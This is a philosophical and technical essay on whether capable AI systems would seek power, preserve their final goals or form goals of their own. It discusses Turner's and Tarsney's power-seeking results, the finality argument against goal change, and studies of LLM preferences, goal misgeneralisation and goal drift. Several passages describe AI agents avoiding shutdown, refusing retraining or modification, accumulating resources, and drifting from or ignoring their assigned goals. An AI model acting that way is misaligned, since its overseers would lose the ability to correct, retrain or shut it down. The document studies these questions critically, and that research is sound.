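Two agents in the university laboratory might have different final goals, one to keep costs low and the other to publish as many papers as possible. Neither would value its own survival for its own sake, but if they were deleted, the first could not renegotiate next year's contracts and the second could not submit next year's papers. Both would also do better with more computing time, so someone who didn't know either agent's goal could still predict that both would ask for it.

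Bostrom allows that some agents would have little reason to seek survival, greater intelligence, new technology or more resources. Survival is useful only to an agent whose goal extends into the future, and a program that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any one copy. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Developing new technology can use more resources than it saves, and equally powerful rivals may already have taken the resources available.

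He expects fewer exceptions for a superintelligent machine without rivals. Even if its goal were to make only 32 paperclips, it could use more equipment to check and recheck that it had made exactly 32. This depends on the machine having no competing preference. Each check is worth less than the one before, so even a slight preference for leaving the world alone would eventually stop it.

Greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to notice when any of these things would help it. Thorstad thinks that Bostrom moves too quickly from this to a prediction about behaviour, because agents do not always pursue money or power that would help them reach their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on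 an even stronger claim, that machines would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can want more money or power without wanting that much, as many people do.

The bank example works because Thorstad has other goals that outweigh the money. The coffee robot has none, and LeCun's safeguards amount to giving it some. So the objection shifts the dispute from how intelligent a machine is to what else it values and how much. Other goals can restrain a machine even if its values don't match ours exactly. Thorstad notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong values, but that wouldn't give it a reason to take over.

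### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle part of this dispute mathematically. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define it for each state s that an agent could be in:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in state s, and V\* is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, each representing a possible final goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

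A small case shows the idea behind the theorem. A robot has two possible actions. One shuts it down for good, and the other lets it choose among three other end states, such as staying permanently in the kitchen, the office or the garage. The robot's goal depends only on its end state. We don't know that goal, so we draw a value for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest value. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and the other action is best with probability 3/4.

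If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the robot has a power of 1/2 in the shutdown state, which is the average of one draw, and 3/4 just after the second action, which is the average of the highest of three draws. The probability that the second action is best is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence. With another distribution, the power would usually be different, but the probability would still be 3/4.

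Turner and colleagues do not need random draws. Any four different values, say 9, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In six of these, shutdown gets the 9, and in the other 18, one of the rooms does. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its value with a room's produces a goal for which the second action is best. This is what they mean by claiming that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

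The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must follow an optimal policy, which even very capable trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to observe its current state. The larger set of options must contain a matching copy of the smaller one. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. An agent that maximized only its reward at the next step would have no general reason to preserve its later options. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they have not proved this.

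More power is also not always better for most goals. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first has only a 1/3 probability of being best. This can happen because power is an average. If one option is worth 10, 4 and 4 to three agents, and another is worth 5 to each, the first has the higher average but two of the three agents prefer the second.

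### Does counting possible goals predict behaviour?

Thorstad objects that the theorem is about a collection of possible goals, whereas a real machine acts on the values it has. If the robot values shutdown at 9 and the three rooms at 4, 2 and 1, it will shut down, even though most ways of shuffling these numbers would have sent it to a room. That majority would matter if training were somewhat like shuffling, so that a slightly different design could easily have produced a robot that avoids shutdown.

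Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers, and add that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering and does not follow from the count. The figure of 3/4 is the right estimate for someone who knows nothing about a machine's goals, and developers usually know something about the goals of the machines they build.

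Thorstad's second objection concerns what counts as one option. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose the robot has nine possible end states in Dreamland and still only three rooms. There are now 12 end states, and by the same reasoning the best one is in Dreamland with probability 3/4. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make most agents harmless by adding enough states to Dreamland.

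A defender of the theorem could reply that no sophisticated agent would fall for this, because it would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent may value nine states as though they were one, nobody can predict its choice by counting states. The same doubt applies to the other side of the comparison, since a robot that wants clean floors everywhere may not care which of three rooms it ends up in.

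The objections are stronger still against the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering anyone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in Thorstad's summary, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might not preserve an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

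### What random agents would choose

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that survives these criticisms. He models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a range of *lotteries*, each of which assigns probabilities to the final outcomes. The wider the range, the more power the position gives.

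He then asks what an agent would choose if its preferences were random. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that no set of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent always maximises its expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Survival fits this model well. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, simply by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well. Thorstad's sheep example makes little difference here, because an agent that kept its freedom could still decide to count sheep.

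Gallow thinks that results of this kind can be too easy. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary but thinks they have consequences. An agent may accept some sacrifice or risk to reach a more powerful position, and goals such as surviving and gathering information are special cases of seeking power.

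The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore considers looser ways of comparing two positions. Two of them allow relabelling, which keeps the same probabilities but assigns them to different outcomes.

| Why position A gives more power than B | What an agent with random preferences does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Is more likely to choose A than B |
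| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a relabelled copy of B's range, and other lotteries | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends a relabelled copy of B's range in every direction | Is more likely to choose A than B |

Some positions can't be ranked in any of these ways, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

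An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. In position A it rules out the bad outcome and expects 1, but in position B it expects only 5/6, so it chooses A. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. It expects 1/3 in position A and 1/2 in position B, so it chooses B. Neither position is simply more powerful, and we can't predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants.

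The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any set of preferences would find that power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many strong competitors, like the present one, where even the most powerful agent cannot control everything and seeking power is risky. In such a world, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting how machines will behave.

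Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has disempowered anyone. When agents want different things and won't defer to one another, they are at least partly competing for power. Tarsney leaves open how often people and machines would compete in this way, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Developers might also give a machine an aversion to seeking power, though someone who knew nothing about its preferences would have to consider an attraction to power equally likely.

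### Why convergence starts from a final goal

All these arguments start with an agent that already has a final goal. Russell gives his robot the goal of delivering coffee, Turner and colleagues give their agent a reward function, and Tarsney gives his a utility function. Tarsney has to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, because they would gain nothing from power, however intelligent they were.

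Greater capability can therefore bring new goals with it, but they are the instrumental goals of step 2 on the five-step scale. If the laboratory's cost-cutting agent secretly copied itself to another computer, without being told to, so that it could go on cutting costs, this would be alarming. But the agent would still be serving a final goal that the director had given it. It would delete the copy if keeping it became too expensive, whereas an agent that valued its own survival for its own sake might keep it anyway. Whether existing systems copy themselves in this way or do similar things is a question for experiments.

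## Would a machine ever replace its own final goals?

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes keeping one's final goals unchanged. If capable machines tend to protect whatever final goals they start with, more capable machines would be less likely to choose their own.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a factory's AI system has the final goal of making paperclips and expects to make 100 of them. An engineer offers to modify it to value staples instead. After the change, it would make 500 staples and no paperclips, and would count this as a success. But it has to decide before the change, while it still values only paperclips. By that standard, keeping its goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth 0, so it refuses, no matter how many staples it would make.

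Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the *finality argument* and describes it as the predominant view among writers on the long-term risks of AI. He also states it without numbers, arguing that a reason to change a final goal would have to come from a higher goal, and by definition no goal ranks above a final one. The argument leads people to fear that a machine with an absurd goal would pursue it relentlessly, and to hope that a machine with the goal of serving humanity would do so forever.

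Even on this argument, a machine might sometimes agree to change its final goal. Suppose the factory's owner plans to scrap any system that values only paperclips, and has a 90 per cent chance of finding this one before it makes any. If the system keeps its goal, it can then expect to make only 10 paperclips. If a version that valued both paperclips and staples would be safe and make 40 of each, the system would accept the modification. It would then value staples for their own sake, though it would have adopted that goal only as a means to more paperclips.

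### What the proof needs

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and can rewrite its own utility function whenever it likes. As in the definition of power by Turner and colleagues, γ discounts what comes later. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that evaluate the future in different ways, including these two:

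Realistic: V = E[u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …]

Hedonistic: V = E[u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + …]

Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, u₀ is the agent's present utility function, and uₖ is the one it will have by step k. The realistic agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, while the hedonistic agent judges each moment by the one it will have then.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the hedonistic agent can then expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest possible total. It types the command and has no further reason to win. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, which is bad by its present standard, so it leaves its goal alone. A third kind, the *ignorant*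 agent, overlooks that changing itself would change its later moves, so it is indifferent to the command and could use it by accident.

The hedonistic agent isn't a clear case of a machine replacing its final goal, since that goal was arguably always a high score, with chess as a means. But the comparison makes the finality argument's assumptions easier to see. For the argument to hold, the machine must have a fixed, explicit goal that it fully understands. It must foresee what a modification would do and judge the result by its present goal. It must also control its own modification. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes the agent makes to itself, not those its creators make.

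### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. A critic on the online forum LessWrong simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it and leaves the wall unfinished. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so there was never a time when she had the goal and failed to pursue it.

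The critic replies that Marian had to press the button to get a blue wall, so it was irrational to decide against pressing it while she still had that goal. Southan answers that the unfinished wall doesn't matter in a future where she no longer wants it blue. He adds that the paper does not predict that machines will abandon their goals, and that machines may have other reasons to keep them.

The critic is right if Marian cares about the wall. If she only cares about achieving whatever aim she has at the time, she loses nothing by changing it. A system that counted paperclips toward its success only while it valued them would likewise have no reason to avoid switching to staples. Whether a machine protects its goal therefore depends on how it evaluates the future, and high intelligence doesn't determine that.

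### Goals and an understanding of the world

Totschnig considers two familiar objections to the finality argument and finds them inconclusive. The first is that people do change their final goals, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that she never had one well-defined final goal, because evolution and society left her with a muddle of motives. The second objection is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that this may be true only of human intelligence.

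His own objection is that a goal depends on an understanding of the world, starting with what the goal means. Suppose a machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it. It would have to decide whether the objects it makes are still paperclips. If it concludes that they aren't, it has no reason to turn the whole world into them. A technical specification would not remove the problem, because its terms also rest on theories. Scientists define the metre by the distance light travels in a tiny fraction of a second, so a machine that found a deep mistake in physics might have to reinterpret an instruction given in metres. People would face a similar problem if someone ordered them to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning. They could report that the order makes no sense, or try to work out what the person who gave it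 would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

Totschnig accepts that the wording of the goal might stay the same. But because nobody can predict how a superhuman machine would come to interpret the words, he counts the reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes. That doesn't follow, because a machine can reach an unpredictable result without choosing it. A machine that works out what its makers meant by "paperclip" is at step 3 of the five-step scale, however strange its answer. It would get closer to step 5 if its makers' words and intentions allowed several readings and it picked one because of its own preference.

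The second part of his objection is that a machine with general intelligence would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from each individual's will. Whichever source is right, he expects the machine to change its original goal when it finds values there.

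Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but a defender of the finality argument could reply in two ways. First, a machine could understand what would make its goal valid without caring whether it was valid, just as Bostrom's agent could learn a moral truth and ignore it. Second, if the machine did care, and gave up making paperclips because they did nothing for human welfare, then welfare was arguably its final goal all along. The Ethics Blog (2022) also objects that Totschnig corrects other people's projections onto AI but still projects a human self-image onto it himself.

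Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but that we also cannot hope for a superhuman servant under our control. The first claim is less certain than the second, because a machine that rejected the goal of making paperclips could adopt another that is just as harmful.

### A reply from computer science

In a commentary in the same journal, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) also rejects the finality argument, but because it assumes too much foresight. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so every machine works with an imperfect one. The factory's system might install an update because it expects to make 110 paperclips instead of 100, without foreseeing that the update will change its goal. Dennis adds that a machine may settle for a good enough option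 when short of time, or prefer a safe option to the one with the highest expected utility when facing uncertainty. She thinks such machines might sometimes change their goals deliberately.

Her point about imperfect models is sound, but it mostly shows that a machine could lose its goal by accident, not that it could choose a new one. If the faulty update left the system valuing staples, neither the system nor anyone else would have chosen that new final goal.

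Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a final goal that can change. A machine with the fixed aim of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough, then turn to something more useful. She thinks many people would call it fully autonomous, although it would only be at step 4, setting itself new tasks that serve a built-in motive. Its makers might also be able to build in values that limit which goals it adopts. In that case, she argues, a machine could be both fully autonomous and friendly, provided people could specify their values accurately.

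### Can a machine learn what to want?

The question about useless paperclips comes from the philosopher Steve Petersen. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argues that most goals are too complicated to program in advance, so a machine would have to learn them. This leads to a puzzle he calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. He still lists this as a problem in *Machines learning values* (2020).

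Petersen's proposed solution is that an agent can make a vague goal more specific without consulting a further goal. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if we say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a final goal. On this view, Scrooge is guided by coherence, or how well his beliefs and desires fit together. Petersen considers coherence too formal to be a goal itself, but it can rule out goals, such as one that both demands and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres.

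Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. An agent with coherent plans needs its future self to cooperate with them, so it has to treat that self's goals as continuous with its own. Software can be copied, which makes a machine's future self hard to distinguish from its descendants. He extends the same connection back to the machine's designers. Their goals are connected with other people's, so the machine ends up looking for a coherent way to respect everyone's goals, and he thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

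The backward step, from sharing goals with successors to serving predecessors, is the least convincing. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they can help achieve them. It gains nothing similar by serving its predecessors, and people often understand exactly what their parents wanted and do something else. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, roughly the figure for an argument with six independent steps that are each 82 per cent likely. He also allows that his argument may not apply to a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many objects as possible of a precise shape from a particular alloy.

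### Would acting for reasons make a machine moral?

Hooker and Kim argue more directly from reason to morality. They hold that an autonomous action must have two explanations, one in terms of circuits or biology and another in terms of the agent's reasons. A household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. Its designers could explain the same behaviour from its program.

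The *generalization principle* requires that an agent could accept everyone acting on its reasons. A self-driving ambulance violates this principle if it uses its siren to save time when carrying non-urgent patients. If all ambulances did so, other drivers would ignore sirens and nobody would save any time. The people who lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding did not violate it. They wanted to withhold information, and lying would achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

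A second principle forbids interfering with other agents' plans. If a robot overrides someone's plan for a certain reason, another agent could have the same reason to override the robot's. Hooker and Kim argue that the robot would then endorse interference with its own plan, and so decide not to do what it has decided to do. But they allow interference that prevents only unethical behaviour, such as grabbing a thief's arm.

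A machine that was autonomous in this Kantian sense need not have chosen its final goals. An earlier version of Hooker and Kim's paper allows designers to implant any goals, as long as the goals are ethical and the machine acts on coherent reasons. It adds that ethics places only "fairly modest constraints on behavior". Such a machine could have good reasons for everything it did without ever getting past step 4.

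The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered a similar Kantian argument by objecting that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. The paperclip system raises the same problem. Suppose it strips a hospital of metal because this will produce more paperclips. If everyone with that reason did the same, there would be still more paperclips, so the action seems to pass the generalization test. The system could also avoid contradicting itself about interference by planning to make paperclips unless its own dismantling would produce more. Hooker and Kim could rightly reply that the hospital has not agreed to be dismantled on those terms, but the system can be consistent without taking the hospital's agreement into account. Acting for reasons may therefore be necessary for morality but not sufficient.

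### Should machines reason about ends?

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about people's objectives and try to learn them. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) welcome this proposal but point out that people sometimes want things that aren't good. They think a machine should judge for itself which ends are worth adopting, and that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends isn't really intelligent. They don't claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense.

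A machine like this could refuse to help with a cruel project, but it could also mistake a good project for a cruel one and resist correction. Adewumi (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, considers responsible human oversight crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Such oversight may be compatible with a machine that reasons about its own ends, because that reasoning doesn't require the authority to act on the result. The laboratory's agent could argue that the tissue samples matter more than low costs and leave the decision to the director.

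### Reflection and retraining

The laboratory's agent chooses its goal if it comes to value the tissue samples by reflecting that nobody can replace them, but not if an engineer retrains it to value them. Retraining can also produce a goal that nobody chose. For example, if the developer retrained the agent to keep better records, and the scoring system happened to reward full freezers, the agent could come to value the samples as a side effect.

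Even if the finality argument is correct, retraining could still change a machine's final goals. At most, the argument gives the machine a reason to refuse retraining, but the machine cannot act on that reason if it has no control over the process. A defender of the argument can therefore accept that machines' final goals will change often and still deny that machines will choose the changes.

Hooker and Kim say that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. The same distinction applies to a change in goals. If the agent revised its goal by reflecting on the facts about the samples, then learning that another laboratory held duplicates should have led it to keep its old goal. Retraining with the same scores could have given it the new goal whatever it knew about duplicates. The retrained agent might still say that it values the samples because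 nobody can replace them, so we could not tell from its explanation alone whether reflection or retraining had changed its goal.

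## Do existing machines form goals of their own?

Some machines already decide what to work on next because researchers built them to. Others learned to follow instructions but sometimes pursue something nobody asked for. People have described both kinds as having goals of their own, so we should check how far up the five-step scale each reaches.

### Machines built to invent their own tasks

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues study agents they call *autotelic*, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In a 2022 survey, they describe these agents as learning to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. The idea was inspired by children's play. A toddler stacks blocks without being asked, and picks up skills that turn out to be useful later.

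Such an agent has to decide which goal to practise. If it chose at random, it would spend much of its time on things it can already do or never will. Many autotelic agents therefore follow a *learning-progress rule*. The agent keeps a record of its competence at each goal, for instance its recent success rate, and picks goals in proportion to how much that competence has lately changed:

P(goal i) = |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + |LP₂| + … + |LPₙ|)

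LPᵢ is the recent change in competence on goal i, and n is the number of goals. Suppose a robot arm has three goals. Its success rate at touching a block has risen from 0.98 to 0.99, a change of 0.01. It has never moved a block that lies beyond its reach, so the change there is 0. Its success rate at stacking two blocks has risen from 0.30 to 0.55, a change of 0.25. The changes add up to 0.26, so the probability that the arm practises touching is about 4 per cent, moving the unreachable block 0 per cent, and stacking about 96 per cent.

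When the arm has mastered stacking, the change shrinks towards zero and the arm switches to another goal. The vertical bars in the formula mean that a fall counts as much as a rise, so if the arm starts getting worse at touching a block, it goes back to practising that. CURIOUS, a system that Colas and colleagues built in 2019 for a simulated robot arm, used a rule of this kind. It also chose some goals at random, so it still occasionally tried a goal at 0 per cent.

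The arm sets its own tasks in one sense, because nobody tells it when to stack blocks. But people wrote the rule, and in CURIOUS they also wrote the list of goals. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, goes further by recombining words it has learned into goals that were not on any list, though people still wrote the procedure for recombining them. An agent that has learned to make animals grow by bringing them food or water can come up with the goal of growing a plant, then find out by trial and error that plants need water.

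More recent systems give language models a similar role. MAGELLAN, which Oudeyer's group published in 2025, learns to predict how much progress an agent would make on a goal it hasn't tried, by generalising from goals with a similar meaning. This helps when there are too many goals to test one by one. In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, a single model sets itself programming problems and tries to solve them. The reward for setting a problem is higher the less often the model solves it, but zero if the model never does. For example, the reward is 0.75 for a problem the model solves in two attempts out of eight, and 0 for one it always solves.

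All these systems are at step 4 because they cannot question the rule they were given. The rule's origin does not settle whether their goals are their own, since evolution gave children their curiosity in much the same way. But a child who starts to draw out of curiosity may come to care about drawing and keep at it long after she has stopped improving, while the robot arm drops stacking once its success rate levels off.

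### Language models with nothing to do

An ordinary language model has no rule for inventing tasks. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied what agents built on such models do when nobody gives them a task. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle with a note that became its starting point for the next. The agent could only store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who gave short answers.

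In seven of the 18 runs, including all six on OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running on o3 devised an ant-colony algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but could not run it, so it looked for bugs by thinking the program through. In four runs the agent experimented on itself. One agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes. In the remaining seven runs, including all three on Claude Opus 4.1, the agent mostly philosophised about its own nature.

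Szeider describes these patterns as spontaneous, but his instructions make that doubtful. He told the agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was designed for continuous exploration and had to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that responds by starting a research project is therefore following its instructions. The agreement between runs of the same model is also less striking than it looks, because Szeider used settings that keep a model's output close to its most probable answer. He thinks the patterns most likely come from the models' training.

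This puts the agents at step 3. The request "do what you want" is very vague, and each model followed its own habits in responding to it, as two new employees would if their manager told them to find something useful to do.

No agent in any run asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. This is weak evidence against the idea that an intelligent system will automatically want to survive, because agents that could only take notes and send messages had little opportunity to do these things. What the agents wrote about their inner lives is even weaker evidence. When Szeider asked all six models to rate how much experience the agents had on a ten-point scale, the same history could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another.

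### Do consistent preferences amount to goals?

A model might have goals that it doesn't mention when left alone. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such goals by asking 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then repeating the question with the order reversed. The 500 outcomes on their list ranged from getting a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

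They then checked whether a single ranking could account for the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for the model answering differently on different occasions. The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If the formula predicts choices well, the preferences are consistent.

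It predicted them better for larger models. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. For the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

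No developer would have wanted some of the rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. The finality argument would predict this, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that present models resist attempts to change them.

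They conclude that value systems have already emerged in AI. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether these preferences motivate a model to do anything. The researchers first repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and found the same consistency, with the fitted rankings predicting 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and the instructions named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the instructions and low in the other. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which version had produced them.

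If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they preferred. In 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, because entries written under instructions urging effort beat ordinary ones 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the models "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2 per cent.

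Consequences did seem to matter to these models when winning would have funded something harmful. Entries written for such causes won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written for no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so an aversion acquired in training can affect how well a model works. Preferences could also affect behaviour other than effort. Zhou and Ackerman mention a study by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences did predict their advice on donations and which requests they refused.

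Even so, the experiment seriously weakens the case for calling the rankings goals, because the models did not try harder for the outcomes they ranked highest. A model that picks a painting to save is filling in something the question left open, which is step 3. Acting on its ranking without being asked would take it to step 4, but not to step 5, because training produced the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend towards similar rankings, and suspect the cause is the training text these models share.

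### Learning the wrong goal

The clearest early demonstration that training can produce a goal nobody intended came from the video game CoinRun. A character runs and jumps through levels full of obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward for collecting a coin. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over the obstacles and avoiding the monsters.

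They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. Reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two goals. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the error much less common.

By Dennett's standard, the agent has the goal of getting to the end, since that goal predicts its behaviour in the altered levels and the goal of getting the coin does not. Nobody gave it that goal on purpose, but the agent didn't choose it either. It decides only when to run and when to jump, so it is a machine at step 1 with a goal its developers didn't intend.

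### Losing hold of a goal

A language model's goal often comes from its instructions, so the goal could also change while the agent is working. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied such changes, which they call *goal drift*, in *Technical Report*. They had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market, and instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The simulation then sent the agent news articles and emails that encouraged it to act against its goal, such as stakeholders' complaints about poor returns. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the goal.

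Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks with and without the pressure. An agent that invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. The agents ended up with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given one to minimise emissions. Adding a reminder that the stated goal was the agent's only goal reduced drift considerably.

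In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which a system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one. The laboratory's agent would do this if it kept cancelling duplicate orders after the director had told it that spending no longer mattered. Intrinsification would be one way to get from step 2 towards step 5. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more the longer they had pursued profits. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never made a wrong purchase in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

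However, the models that drifted had probably not come to value profits. When Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings of characters, the models tended to produce more gibberish, and this tendency grew with the number of examples. An agent that does this is copying a pattern rather than pursuing a goal. Arike and colleagues consider this explanation only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

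In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, most of them from 2025. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted under pressure from articles and emails. The newer models were less reliable when they took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio after that model had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons step by step before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a long phase of pursuing the instrumental goal.

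Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions from maximising profits to minimising emissions halfway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had ignored the change or failed to notice it. Ignoring it would fit the finality argument, which predicts that a machine will protect its goal. But the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, which makes failing to notice more likely, since a model protecting its goal should do so better when it can reason first.

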